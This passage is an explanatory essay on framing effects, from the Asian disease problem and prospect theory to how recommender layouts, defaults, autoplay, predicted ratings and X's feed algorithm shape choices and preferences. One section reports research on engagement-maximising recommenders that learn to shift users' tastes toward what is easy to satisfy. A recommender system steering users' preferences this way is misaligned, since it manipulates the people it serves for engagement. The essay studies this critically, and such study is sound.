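### Prospect theory's explanation

Tversky and Kahneman explain the disease problem with prospect theory, which they published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than as final states of the world. The phrase "200 people will be saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "400 people will die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

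A value function, v, then converts gains and losses into subjective value. The curve flattens as the amounts grow, so the first 200 lives saved add more value than the last 200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property known as loss aversion. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a version in which a gain of x has value x^0.88 and a loss of x has value −2.25 × x^0.88. These figures are medians across their participants, and applying them to lives is only an illustration.

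For the wording about lives saved, the two programmes have the values

v(200) = 200^0.88 ≈ 106 for the sure programme, and
1/3 × v(600) = 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 for the gamble.

The sure programme wins. For the wording about deaths, the values are

v(−400) = −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 for the sure programme, and
2/3 × v(−600) = −2/3 × 2.25 × 600^0.88 ≈ −418 for the gamble.

Now the gamble is the less bad option. The reversal comes from the flattening of the curve. Loss aversion plays no part, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both losses and so cannot change which is larger. The calculation uses the stated probabilities, but the theory replaces them with decision weights, which are lower than the stated probabilities when those are moderate or high. This tends to make a sure gain even more attractive relative to the gamble, and a sure loss even more unpleasant.

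### How well the effect holds up

The disease problem has replicated much better than the anchoring experiments with social security numbers. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the Many Labs project, which tested it and 12 other psychological effects on 36 samples totalling 6,344 participants. According to Kühberger, the framing effect was d = 0.60, meaning that the two groups differed by 0.6 standard deviations. He compares this to raising the share of people who choose an option from 36% to 64%, a gap of 28 percentage points, which is a little over half the 50-point gap in the original experiment. The size of the effect varied little between samples.

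*To save or lose?* (Im and Chen, 2022) analysed how 102,830 people in 49 countries answered a version of the problem. It found the effect in every country, with an average size close to that in Many Labs. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports on 88,181 people in 47 countries, but its data came from the same global survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

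Kühberger's review also covers a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, in which 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss. A later meta-analysis of framing studies found an effect of d = 0.52 after allowing for unpublished null results. The effect size depends on the task and design, and ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 across the types of study compared. Researchers have found no consistent link between people's thinking style and their susceptibility to framing.

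In a recent failed replication, *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 to imagine that they were in charge of their state's pandemic policy and that ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. The share choosing the sure option differed by only about 5 percentage points between the two wordings, which was not statistically significant. Gaines compares this result with 11 others from 2020, most of which showed effects at least as large as in Many Labs, so it may not mean that wording matters less when a decision feels real. Among his respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, the gap was about 20 points, although this group was too small for the result to be significant.

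His wording may also have mattered. The version about lives saved offered to save "200 of those 600 people", which makes it harder to forget the other 400. Gaines doubts that this explains much, because the answers to the version about deaths differed most from the original results.

There is less evidence on attribute framing, though most of it supports an effect. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of 25 food studies in which positive descriptions considerably improved people's attitudes (d = 0.82) but hardly changed their intentions (d = 0.05). The effect of a label also shrinks or disappears when people can try the product.

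Goal framing has an even weaker effect. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety with little-to-no concomitant benefits* (2022), by Dorison and more than 500 co-authors, tested it on 15,929 people in 84 countries. Participants read four recommendations, such as wearing a mask in public. Some also read that they had much to gain by following them, and others that they had much to lose by not doing so. The loss message raised intentions to follow the advice by 0.03 on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. Average intentions were already 6.47 out of 7, which left little room for an increase, but attitudes to pandemic policies also barely changed, even though they had plenty of room to. Anxiety was higher after the loss message (2.58 on a five-point scale) than after the gain message (2.30), and the difference was similar across countries.

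This result is compatible with the disease problem because Dorison and colleagues gave people no sure option, gamble or probabilities, so the calculation from prospect theory does not apply. Their study matters to the measurement of well-being because the two messages would look equally good if judged by what people intended to do, although one of them made people more anxious.

### Whether the descriptions are equivalent

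Many critics of the disease problem accept its percentages but deny that its wordings are equivalent. The description of the sure programme mentions the 200 people who will be saved and leaves out the other 400. A reader may take it to mean that at least 200 people will be saved, just as someone who says she has £10 for lunch may have £15. The reader may likewise take the other wording to mean that at least 400 people will die. The sure programme then saves 200 or more people in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second. The gamble, whose outcomes are both spelled out, still saves 200 on average. It would therefore be consistent to choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

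The psychologist David Mandel found that people often read the sure option this way. Researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity by writing "exactly 200". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson reported that the framing effect survived this change, but Mandel disputed what could be concluded from their result.

Other experiments changed the description of the gamble. In a study by Kühberger and Carmen Tanner, 30% of participants chose the gamble when they read the usual description in terms of gains, and 61% did when they read it in terms of losses. When the researchers left out the chance that no one would be saved (in the gain version) or that no one would die (in the loss version), the framing effect disappeared, with 52% and 48% choosing the gamble. When they mentioned only that chance, the figures were 23% and 78%. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 1,119 people in China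 and confirmed this pattern in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*.

Prospect theory doesn't easily explain these results. Under prospect theory, an outcome of zero has a value of zero, so leaving it out of the description should change nothing. Fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, explains the results better. It holds that people reduce numbers to their gist, so that "200 people will be saved" becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some will be saved or none will". The sure programme then looks better because it avoids "none". If the gamble's description leaves out that possibility, both options reduce to "some will be saved", and people have no reason to prefer either.

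DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested these possibilities together. A description can mention an option's good part, its bad part or both, which gives nine ways of describing a sure option and a gamble in each frame. In the standard problem, the description of the sure option mentions only survivors in one frame and only deaths in the other. DeKay and Dou call this comparison mismatched, and call a comparison matched when the descriptions mention the same parts in both frames. Their 906 online participants and 521 students still showed a framing effect in matched comparisons, but it was smaller. The effect remained even when the descriptions were complete, although only 97 people took part in that comparison.

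DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom read complete descriptions. Each person made four choices, all in the same frame, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

| What the descriptions mention | Chose the gamble (gains) | Chose the gamble (losses) |
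|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both parts of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Gains: good part of the sure option, bad part of the gamble. Losses: the reverse | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| Gains: bad part of the sure option, good part of the gamble. Losses: the reverse | 62.0% | 20.7% |

Complete descriptions reduced the gap from about 24 percentage points to about 10, so incomplete descriptions seem to account for more than half of the standard effect, but not all of it. Selective descriptions can also widen the gap to 71 points or reverse it, even when every statement in them is true. Most earlier studies had found no effect with complete descriptions, but they were usually small, and DeKay thinks chance may explain why their results differed.

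DeKay's best explanation for the remaining gap is the word "not". "400 people will not be saved" seems less bad than "no one will be saved", and "200 people will not die" seems less good than "no one will die". When the sure option is described completely, "not" therefore makes the bad part seem less bad if the wording is about gains, and the good part seem less good if it is about losses. DeKay had not registered this explanation in advance, but it also fits the 2024 data better than the versions of fuzzy-trace theory he tested.

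### What a speaker's wording can tell a listener

Two complete descriptions of the same outcome may still tell a listener different things. If a speaker mentions how many people will be saved rather than how many will die, the listener may learn something from that choice. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two descriptions "information equivalent" only if a listener can draw no relevant conclusion from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only when the descriptions are information equivalent.

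Their explanation is that speakers tend to describe things by whatever is higher than expected. People are more likely to call a glass half full if they expected it to be empty. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to minced beef. The label "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean, and "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who knows little about beef can sensibly use the hint.

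Kühberger concludes that framing effects show how well people use language, not that they are irrational. This is plausible for the beef example, but he applies it too widely. To rule out the possibility that people take the wording as a hint, researchers would have to tell them it was picked at random, which rarely happens in experiments or in ordinary life. So the evidence often doesn't show whether people are drawing a reasonable conclusion from the wording or just responding to a pleasant word.

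At least one of Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 results is hard to explain as a sensible use of hints. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance to gain $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance to lose $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were the choices of 73% of people, while only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss.

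When the two choices are added together, the popular combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular one gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When another group of 86 people saw the combinations already added, all of them chose the better one. People in a similar experiment with real money made the same kind of mistake. Whatever people inferred from how the decisions were laid out, it didn't justify giving up $10 in every outcome.

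### From group percentages to individuals

Each student who answered the disease problem in 1981 read only one wording, so the researchers could not observe whether anyone's choice changed with the wording. Kühberger writes that about 75% of the participants showed the effect, but the figures do not establish this, because a student who chose the sure programme after reading about lives saved might also have chosen it after reading about deaths.

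The percentages do set limits. Let S be the share of people who would choose the sure programme under either wording, and P the share who would switch in the predicted direction, from the sure programme to the gamble, when the wording changes from lives saved to deaths. Let O be the share who would switch in the opposite direction. If the two groups were alike, then

S + P = 72% and S + O = 22%, so P − O = 50%.

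Since O cannot be negative, P must be at least 50%. P also cannot exceed 72%, the share of people who choose the sure programme when reading about lives saved, because everyone counted in P makes that choice. The share of people who would have made the same choice under both wordings could be anywhere from 6% to 50%.

Later studies with smaller gaps between the two framings leave more doubt about how many people switch. In one online panel from *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of people chose the sure option when it was described in terms of gains, and 41.0% when it was described in terms of losses. Between 33% and 59% would therefore switch as predicted, choosing the sure option for gains and the risky one for losses. With DeKay's complete descriptions, the range is about 10% to 35%.

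Many people may also switch their choices even when the average effect is small. Among Gaines's respondents who knew no one who had died of COVID, 54% chose the sure option in one version and 48% in the other. It could be that 6% would switch and the rest would ignore the wording, or that 52% would switch in one direction and 46% in the other, leaving almost nobody with a consistent choice. A company that shows each user one of two screens and finds a six-point difference between them likewise can't tell from that difference how many users would switch.

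Showing everyone both wordings does not reliably identify the people whose choices ignore the frame, because people who notice that the options are the same may repeat their first answer to look consistent. Researchers therefore need further assumptions or a cleverer design.

### If the response is reasonable

The film service's customer joins when the wording is "discount" and declines when it is "surcharge". If she is responding to a pleasant word, it is hard to say which choice shows what she wants. But she may have taken "discount" as a sign that membership is unusually cheap, and "surcharge" as a sign that the company squeezes its customers. In that case she wants good value from a decent company under both wordings, but her beliefs about the offer differ, and her reasoning contains no mistake. To learn what would be good for her, the company would have to find out what she believed,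 which is not in its sign-up records.

A reasonable response to a hint can still leave a shopper worse off if the hint is false. A butcher can truthfully label beef "75% lean" when most beef on sale is 80% lean, and a shopper who infers that it is leaner than usual will think too highly of it. Online, a company may have tested many wordings, defaults and layouts, and kept whichever sold the most memberships. Customers who take the wording as a hint from someone who knows the product are then mistaken, because the company chose it only for how well it persuaded earlier customers.

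## How screens and algorithms frame choices

The film service's sign-up page has one frame that matters, the word "discount" or "surcharge". A screen on a video or shopping service usually has several at once. The service chooses the order of the items, preselects some options, plays the next video automatically, shows ratings beside the titles and leaves nearly all of its catalogue off the screen.

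Order is the clearest case of a frame, because moving a video from first place to third doesn't change the video. A default, the option that takes effect if the user does nothing, is nearly as clear, although changing it takes a little effort. With autoplay, for example, the next episode plays unless the user stops it. A displayed rating is more doubtful, because a user who responds to it may be learning what other people thought. The set of items on the screen is the hardest to classify. If Ana can search the whole catalogue, leaving a video off the screen doesn't formally change her options, but it comes close to removing the video from them if she has never heard of it and so can't search for it.

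### Position on the page

People mostly click on the first few items in a list, a tendency called position bias. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) describes an experiment to measure a search engine's "performative power", meaning its ability to steer traffic by rearranging its results.

A service that ignores position bias will mistake prominence for appeal. A common correction treats a click as the product of two probabilities:

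P(click) = P(item is looked at) × P(click if looked at).

In an invented example, everyone looks at the item in first place, and 40% of people look at the one in third. Users click item A 20% of the time when it is first, and item B 12% of the time when it is third. B is more attractive even though A gets more clicks, because 12/40 = 30% of the people who see B click on it, compared with 20% for A. If the two swapped places, the model would predict clicks from 30% of users for B and 0.4 × 20% = 8% for A.

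The service rarely knows where people look, so it estimates how many see each position by moving items around at random. If 20% of people click on video A in first place and 8% in third, the service concludes that 8/20 = 40% of people look that far down. This assumes that A is equally attractive in both places. Suppose instead that 60% of people look at third place, but A seems less promising there, so only 13.3% of those who see it click. The service would record the same 8% and attribute the whole fall to people not looking. The method can separate attention from taste only by assuming that the layout does not affect taste.

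The error may be harmless if a low position reduces the appeal of A and B in the same proportion, since B still beats A whenever they appear in the same place. But a viewer who already knows A may ignore its position, while one who has never heard of B may take third place as a sign that it is worse. The comparison between A and B then depends on where they appear.

There is some evidence for the assumption. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) describes an experiment by Ursu on the travel site Expedia, in which some people saw hotels in random order and others saw them in Expedia's order of relevance. The order affected which hotels people examined but, once Ursu had allowed for that, not which ones they bought, as the click model predicts. Hotels are a favourable case, though, because they are expensive and buyers look at them closely. Other researchers have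 found that people stop partway down a list both because looking further takes effort and because they believe the best items come first. An analyst who leaves out that belief will overestimate the effort.

Schleef's own experiment used gambles with prizes of $0, $5 and $10, so that people's choices could be compared with a separate measure of what they wanted. After measuring each participant's attitude to risk, Schleef offered lists of gambles selected and ordered by one of two algorithms. One ranked the gambles by their estimated value to the participant. The other gave equal weight to that value and to keeping the expected payout low, as a platform with its own costs might. Under both algorithms, participants were more likely to choose gambles near the top. Under the second, they went further down the list but still chose gambles of lower average value.

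Participants then stated how much they would pay to use the first algorithm for a final ten rounds. On average they would pay something, but the amount was largely unrelated to how much they would have gained from it. This is a problem for Lyngs and colleagues' suggestion that users should choose how a system infers their preferences, because people who cannot tell how well a ranking serves them are unlikely to choose well between rankings.

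### Defaults

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied how much of Google's lead over Bing reflects what users want. They recruited 2,354 desktop computer users, 96% of whom searched mostly on Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments.

| Treatment | What the researchers did | What Google users did |
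|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked them to pick a default search engine and helped them set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered most of them $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 58% of those offered $10 switched, and 33% of the switchers then kept Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was 46% after two months |

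When Google users had to make an active choice of search engine and switching took no effort, almost none left Google, which seems strong evidence that they preferred it. But of the people offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% did so, and 33% of those then chose to keep it, or about 19% of the whole group. Allcott and colleagues explain the difference as learning. Of those who actively kept Bing, 66% reported that it was better than they had expected. On this explanation, people first chose Google because of a mistaken belief about Bing, and experience corrected it, much as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis would predict. However, 57% also reported that they had got used to Bing, so some of them may have formed a new preference rather than discovered an old one.

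The default-change group poses the greatest problem for anyone who infers preferences from behaviour. Bing's share among those who accepted fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked people who were still using Bing why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Many of these people kept using Bing only because nobody had reminded them to switch, though most analysts would take two months of regular use as evidence that they liked it.

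Many participants had only a weak preference between Google and Bing. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, and $10 raised it to 64%, but even $25 raised it only to 74%. The default therefore determines which search engine people with weak preferences use, and also affects some people with strong ones. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimate that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points and cost each consumer $73 a year, because many would keep using Bing despite strongly preferring Google. The $73 figure depends on the model's assumption that each user places a definite value on each search engine, which inattention or wrong beliefs can hide.

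Another treatment in the experiment reversed the order of Bing's ordinary search results. People rated Bing lower for relevance and overall quality, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. Chance could explain that fall, though the experiment was too small to rule out a fall of up to 9 points.

### Autoplay

Autoplay makes watching the next episode the default whenever one ends. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports an experiment with 76 regular Netflix users in the United States, half of whom turned the feature off for 10 to 17 days. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who compared viewing during the experiment with the previous six months.

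People without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day than the control group, in sessions about 17 minutes shorter. Before the study, the average participant had watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. With autoplay off, the pause between programmes grew by about 24 seconds, while the time between sessions did not clearly change. People seem to have started watching as often as before but stopped sooner.

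The 21 minutes is a difference between the groups, not a drop from anyone's usual viewing. Daily viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose less among those without autoplay. The exact figure is also uncertain, because each group had 38 people and the study lasted less than three weeks. Nobody may have been watching during some of the lost minutes, since several participants mentioned using Netflix to fall asleep and one played a programme for the dog.

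It is hard to tell from the experiment whether autoplay made people watch more than they wanted. Beforehand, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Yet 62% disagreed that they liked programmes to continue automatically, although they all had autoplay on. Afterwards, participants were divided about whether autoplay's effects outweighed its convenience.

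### How large the effects are on average

Setting a default or reordering options is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers people while leaving them free to choose. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger effects than those that provided information or reminders. Mertens and colleagues also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish successful nudges than failures.

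Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that estimates how many results are missing and corrects for them. The average effect fell to 0.04. The data favoured no average effect by about 34 to 1 for nudges that provide information, and by about 9 to 1 for those that help people carry out their intentions. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change how choices are structured, with a corrected average of 0.12 and a plausible range from 0 to 0.43.

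The title of the reply suggests that nudges don't work, which is more than its results support. Maier and colleagues found that effects differed widely between studies, so some nudges might work even if the average is zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) develops this point. In the data, 91% of the estimates are positive. The correction assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, many nudges must backfire, and researchers must have left those results out of the literature. The same data could also arise if few nudges backfire, most do very little and a small number work well, and the data alone can't show which explanation is right. Using a method that does not assume a bell curve, Replication Index estimates that about 72% of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again in an exact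 repetition.

The average effect of all kinds of nudges is a poor guide to the effect of any one nudge, as the blog Data Colada also argued about this meta-analysis. The largest effect in it, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. It was so high partly because everyone who finished the dish got the same maximum score. That left little variation in the scores, and d is the difference between groups divided by that variation. When the outcome was calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

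The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* adds that a nudge is more likely to work if it steers people toward something they already wanted. If that is generally true, nudges have less power to create preferences than the anchoring experiments of 2003 suggested. But a default can still keep people with an option they don't want, as happened to the Google users who forgot to switch back.

### Ratings that change the user's rating

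Many services predict how much a user will like an item, display the prediction as a number of stars, and later ask for the user's own rating, which they use to check the prediction and train the system. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review a series of experiments, many of them their own, which show that the user's rating depends on the prediction they saw. The rating is therefore not a sound basis for either use.

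In one set of experiments, researchers randomly raised or lowered predicted ratings, some real and some made up, before showing them to people. On a scale of one to five stars, raising the prediction by one star raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars. This happened with films, television programmes, songs and jokes. It happened even when people had just watched the programme, so faded memory cannot be the whole explanation. In another set of experiments, which involved real purchases, people named the price they would pay for songs. Each extra star in the predicted rating raised that price by almost 20%, even when everyone had to listen to a sample first.

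These effects have held up better than the anchoring experiments with social security numbers, perhaps because a prediction looks informative. A viewer can reasonably give it some weight when deciding whether to watch a film, but she has less obvious reason to do so afterwards, when rating how much she liked it. Adomavicius and colleagues call the effect "preference pollution". Average ratings from other users had about the same effect as personalised predictions, and showing both had no larger effect than showing one.

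The researchers tested seven ways of displaying the prediction, and none removed the effect. Graphical displays reduced it when people answered in numbers, which fits the idea of scale compatibility from research on preference reversals. But star ratings also influenced prices given in cents, so the effect does not require a shared scale. Lists of recommended items without ratings had no detectable effect on how people rated the items afterwards. A service could therefore avoid influencing viewers' ratings of a film by recommending it without a predicted rating.

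The effect makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have rated a film 3 stars if she had seen no prediction, but the service shows her a prediction of 4. If she moves 0.35 of the way towards it, she gives the film 3.35. The service then records an error of 0.65 stars, about a third less than its real error of 1 star.

The error can shrink as more people rate the film. If the service shows 3.35 to the next viewer with the same taste, she will give about 3.12, and the one after that about 3.04. In this simplified case, the ratings drift back towards 3 because each viewer moves only part of the way from 3 towards the number she sees. The drift would be slower if old ratings stayed in the average, and it would stop if low predictions kept everyone from watching the film.

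### Recommendations as reference points

A recommendation may also change how people feel about the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model a person who treats the recommended action as a reference point and is reluctant to depart from it. One of their examples is a judge who sees a defendant's risk score. A judge who releases a defendant rated high-risk may fear blame if the decision turns out badly, and loss aversion could have a similar effect without any outside pressure.

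A simplified version applies to a feed. Let v(A) and v(B) be what two films are worth to a viewer when neither carries a recommendation, and let c be the discomfort of passing over a recommended one. If the service recommends A, she chooses B only when

v(B) − v(A) > c.

With v(A) = 6, v(B) = 7 and c = 2, she watches A if the service recommends it, although she would have picked B from a plain list. If the service recommends B, she watches B. Each choice is consistent with her feelings at the time, but the service cannot tell from either click alone which film she would have preferred without a recommendation. A choice against the recommendation is more informative, because it shows that she values the other film by more than c above the recommended one.

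McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that people with such preferences will follow recommendations too often. More accurate advice is one remedy, but they show that an algorithm can also improve decisions by giving advice only when it is very likely to help. Commercial feeds can do little of this, since they can't show an empty screen and every item on them is a recommendation of some kind.

### Tastes that become training data

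A user's taste before she opens the app, which this section has so far treated as given, changes with use. Over months, the service's recommendations affect what she watches, what she watches affects what she comes to like, and the service uses her clicks to choose what to recommend next.

Part of the problem is missing data. A service knows how Ana responds to the videos it has shown her, but almost nothing about how she would respond to the rest. If her history contains no jazz, she may dislike it or may never have been shown any. A common correction, inverse propensity scoring, weights each observation by one divided by the probability of observing it. If a kind of video had a 5% chance of appearing in the data, each response to it counts 20 times. Adomavicius and colleagues note that the method depends on estimating those probabilities well and can give erratic results, since a few rare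 observations may dominate. The method also assumes that the missing responses reflect preferences Ana already has. That assumption fails if she would have developed a taste for jazz only by watching it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict how a new system would change users' preferences before a service deploys it. They were concerned about systems that use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to maximise engagement over a long period. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them, so such a system has an incentive to move users towards those tastes, even if nobody designed it to.

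Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and what they chose, and uses it to simulate how tastes would develop under a different recommender. In the model, a user's tastes at time t are a list of numbers u, a video's features are another list x, and the value of the video to her is the product x·u, the sum of each feature multiplied by her taste for it. The researchers then need a way to judge whether a change in taste is suspicious. They compare the value of the recommended videos under the tastes that the system produced with their value under some reference tastes that they consider safe:

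D = sum over time of (x·u under the system − x·u under the reference tastes).

A large D means that the videos suit only the tastes the system has produced in the user. The researchers used two sets of reference tastes: the user's initial tastes and those she would have developed from random recommendations. They call the changes in taste under random recommendations "natural" shifts.

The test used simulated users whose true tastes were known. These users gradually adapted their tastes to what they expected to see, and their choices were more predictable for some tastes than for others. The table shows the total value of the recommended videos over time under each set of tastes.

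| Recommender | Tastes the system produced | Initial tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate engagement, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty for large shifts in taste, the long-term system had the highest engagement, but the videos it recommended would have had negative value for the same users with their original tastes. The penalty removed most of this gap but reduced engagement by almost 30%. The immediate-engagement system also shifted tastes, though less, so optimising only for immediate engagement does not fully solve the problem.

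This shows that the incentive can produce the behaviour, but not how often it does so in real services. Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that not every real setting does. The penalised systems also did well partly because the researchers judged them by the same measures used to train them. To infer tastes from choices, the method has to assume how tastes lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues found that it worked fairly well under one mistaken version of that assumption. But it attributes each choice to an underlying taste, so if the order of items on the screen produced the choice, the model will record a change of taste.

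### Changes that the user welcomes

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that distance from a baseline is the wrong test because people also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole area of cooking. He would be grateful to a recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms, even though it would move him away from both his initial and his "natural" preferences. A recommender that left his tastes alone might preserve a dislike he wants to lose.

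Carroll and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They call their list of safe shifts incomplete and accept that it will sometimes penalise a harmless system. It can still be useful as a warning, but the objection shows that measuring how far a person's tastes have moved cannot establish whether the move was good for her. Random recommendations are also an odd standard for what is natural, since hardly anyone forms tastes by sampling a catalogue at random.

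Ashton and Franklin propose telling users what the system thinks they like, for example musicals from the 1970s, and letting them correct it. A system that could predict how a recommendation would affect a user's tastes could also ask for consent beforehand, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. They admit that this would not end manipulation, because a system might first change users' meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) and then get consent to change the others. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

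### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives a reason to doubt that turning off a feed's algorithm brings back a user's earlier preferences if the feed has changed them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which involved 4,965 active users in the United States in the summer of 2023. At the time, X offered a feed ordered by its algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user followed. The researchers paid each participant to use one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

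| Outcome, as a difference from those who stayed on their original feed | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Share following any conservative account | +3.7 percentage points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

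The group in which the algorithm was switched off was about three times as large as the group in which it was switched on, so the lack of an effect there isn't due to a smaller sample. Neither change detectably affected party loyalty, hostility between parties or life satisfaction. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement without any measurable gain in reported well-being, although seven weeks may be too short for one to appear.

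Gauthier and colleagues trace the lasting effect to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. The researchers found that after the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched.

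Switching the algorithm off did not undo its apparent effect. The evidence for this is indirect because the effects of switching it on and off were measured in different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. The difference between the two effects remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on measured characteristics, but they accept that unmeasured differences could explain part of it.

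The result also makes it harder to find a neutral baseline. If an algorithm suggested many of the accounts a user follows, it has influenced both her list of accounts and the chronological feed drawn from it, even though she chose each account deliberately and the list seems to show what she wants. Comparing the algorithmic feed with the chronological one will then underestimate how much the algorithm has changed.

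### Frames that a platform keeps because they work

Averaging the answers to the disease problem gives its two wordings equal weight, because about half of the participants read each. A platform also shows its users many frames, but their effects do not cancel out over millions of sessions, because the platform does not pick frames at random. It tests them and keeps the ones that raise engagement.

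This selection goes on all the time. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. The control group's recommendation system stayed as it was at the start, while the treatment group had the live system, which Netflix kept updating throughout the test.

Suppose a video service tries four layouts for a week each and measures how many minutes a day its average user watches with each one.

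| Layout | Lectures | Match highlights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 |

Across the four layouts, users spend an average of 10 minutes on lectures and 10 on highlights. The service keeps the fourth layout because it has the highest total, and uses it for the other 48 weeks of the year. Over the whole year, users average 8.2 minutes on lectures and 13.7 on highlights. An analyst would conclude from these records that users much prefer highlights, and a recommender trained on them would show more highlights. A second year of data would make the estimate more precise and move it further from an even split.

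The team that ran the test may not have intended to favour highlights. It wanted to find the layout people liked best and used total minutes as evidence. But the layouts that lengthen sessions do so partly by drawing people towards whatever is easiest to keep watching, so the choice of layout and the apparent taste for highlights have the same cause.

Small average effects are also less reassuring when companies can select the nudges that work best. The corrected average from the nudge studies is 0.04 standard deviations, so a nudge picked at random would on average do almost nothing. But the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, as Replication Index calculates from the same model. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if a company could try ten nudges and identify the best, that one would have an expected effect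 of about 0.04 + 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.5 standard deviations. A platform can try far more than ten. However, this calculation is only an illustration, because nudges in feeds may vary less than nudges in cafeterias and pension plans, and no test identifies the best one perfectly.

A service that has recorded which layout each user saw can correct for some of this. In the invented example, an analyst who gave the four layouts equal weight would recover the even split between lectures and highlights. That average would still depend on which four layouts the designers happened to try, and nothing in the data justifies weighting them equally. The correction also becomes less reliable as the service settles on one layout, because the records of the others grow old while users' tastes adapt to the one they see. The service cannot correct in this way for layouts it has never tried, because it has no records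 of them.

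## When users act against their own considered preferences

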